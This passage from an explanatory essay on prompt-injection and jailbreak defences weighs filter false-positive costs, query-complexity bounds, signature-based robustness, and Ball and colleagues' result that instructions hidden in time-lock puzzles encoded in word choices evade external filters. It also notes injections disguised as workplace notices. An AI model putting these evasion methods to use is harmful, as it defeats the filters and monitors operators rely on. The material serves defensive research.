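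Suppose the cooking assistant receives a million messages a day, 100 of them attacks. The windowed filter of 2023 flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions on average. At that rate, it would stop about 89,000 ordinary messages a day, or about 890 for each attack, even if it caught every attack. The operator could loosen the threshold until the filter flagged only 0.1% of ordinary messages, or about ten per attack. But at that setting, random search still succeeded on 62% of requests in Boreiko and colleagues' test.

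The choice may be worse for prompt injections. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, many of the texts that got past detectors looked like routine workplace notices. Nasr and colleagues doubt that a detector could flag such texts, especially out of context, without blocking many more genuine notices.

The operator often needs little computation by comparison. A paraphraser with seven billion parameters that reads 100 tokens and writes 100 more uses about 2.8 × 10¹² operations per message. A million messages a day would take 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about four hours on the processor assumed above. The loss of quality matters more, since paraphrasing lowered scores on ordinary instructions by about 10%, and every user would bear that loss even when no one is attacking.

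### Can a minimum cost be proved?

All these estimates come from attacks that somebody has tried, and an untried attack may need less computation. Jain and colleagues therefore asked in their fourth question whether theory could establish the minimum computation that any attack on a given gray-box defence would need. A certificate on the number of changed tokens doesn't answer this, because it rules out some attacks but doesn't show how hard the others are to find.

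Such a result is hard even to state, because if a working attack text exists for a fixed system, a very short program can print it. That program exists even if nobody knows what it should print, so no theorem can rule it out. Cryptographers avoid the problem by choosing a key at random and proving that no efficient program succeeds against most keys. A proof about a language model would similarly need something random that the attacker doesn't know.

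#### Counting queries

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) measure protection by the number of queries an attacker needs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training examples or the resulting parameters. This is close to the gray-box attacker of Jain and colleagues. The attacker may ask the classifier for q yes-or-no answers and must then commit to a plan for altering inputs. The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker can, in at least 99% of cases, do at least half as much damage as an attacker who knows the classifier completely.

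Their lower bound follows from counting. With q yes-or-no answers there are at most 2^q possible sequences of replies, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans. If no single plan works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced, all the plans together cover at most 2^q × s of them. To succeed in 99% of cases, the attacker therefore needs

q ≥ log₂(0.99 / s)

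If the best single plan works against one classifier in a million (s = 10⁻⁶), the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Guaranteeing a thousand queries would require s to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so training would have to produce extremely varied classifiers.

Głuch and Urbanke prove useful bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs in two artificial tasks. When points on two parallel lines are classified by the label of the nearest training example, this number grows in proportion to the number of training examples. When a simple kind of neural network separates two spheres, it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies a similar quantity, the number of queries a perfect attacker needs, and relates it to the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier.

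Nobody has calculated s for a large language model, but the transfer experiments suggest that it is not tiny. The images that Carlini and Wagner altered to fool one copy of a defended image classifier also fooled a separately trained copy 98% of the time. With s near 0.98, the lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs is less than one. Hiding the parameters forces an attacker to query the model only if different training runs leave different weaknesses.

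#### Borrowing hardness from cryptography

A bound on computation would be closer to what Jain and colleagues wanted. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, prove that a classifier can be safe from attackers with limited computing power even though successful attacks on it exist. Their construction has three parts:

1. They start from a task and a classifier that an attacker can fool with small changes to the input.
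2. They attach a digital signature to each input. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but producing a valid one for a new input requires a private key.
3. The new classifier checks the signature first. If the check fails, it rejects the input as tampered with, and otherwise it classifies the input as before.

An attacker who alters the input must forge a matching signature. An attacker with unlimited computation can do this by trying every possible signature, but a polynomial-time attacker (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) cannot if the signature scheme is secure. Each input contains its own public key, which an error-correcting code spreads over many bits so that a small change to the input cannot replace the key.

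Garg and colleagues also prove a converse result that if computationally limited attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, and the inputs are easy to sample, then some problems are hard to solve on average even though their solutions are easy to check. Mathematicians widely assume that such problems exist but haven't proved it. Any answer to Jain and colleagues' question that relies on limited computing power would probably need a similar assumption.

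This defence is very different from a perplexity filter. The protection comes entirely from the signature, and the underlying classifier is as easy to fool as before. A signature can show that nobody has altered a recipe page since its author signed it, but not that the author is honest, and an attacker could sign a page too. The proof also covers only small changes to an existing input, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can write the whole message. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can help with natural tasks such as recognising images.

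#### Hardness on the attacker's side

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses the same tools against the defender, proving that for some language models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers. One known example requires squaring a number repeatedly, with each step depending on the previous result. In the proof, an attacker hides an instruction inside such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking message. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, or even tell that the message contains one.

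Ball and colleagues extend the result by showing that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter can detect the messages, even one slower than the model. They also show that some harmful outputs are equally hard to recognise. A filter that edits prompts also fails if the hidden message is encoded like a watermark that survives such edits, which is relevant to paraphrasing defences.

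Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their theorems show only that there are models for which this is true, not that the models in use are among them. They acknowledge that their models are contrived, but respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. An ordinary chatbot wouldn't normally look for puzzles in a harmless question, although a developer or intruder could presumably train one to do something similar.

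The main theorem also assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this by arguing that anyone with an equally capable, trustworthy filter would not need the untrusted model. But PromptArmor used GPT-4.1 both to screen for injections and to run the agent. Its operator distrusts the model only because attackers can easily mislead it, and a second copy with a different task can help prevent that. The theorem does not rule out such a defence, and no theorem yet shows how much effort an attacker needs at minimum to break it.
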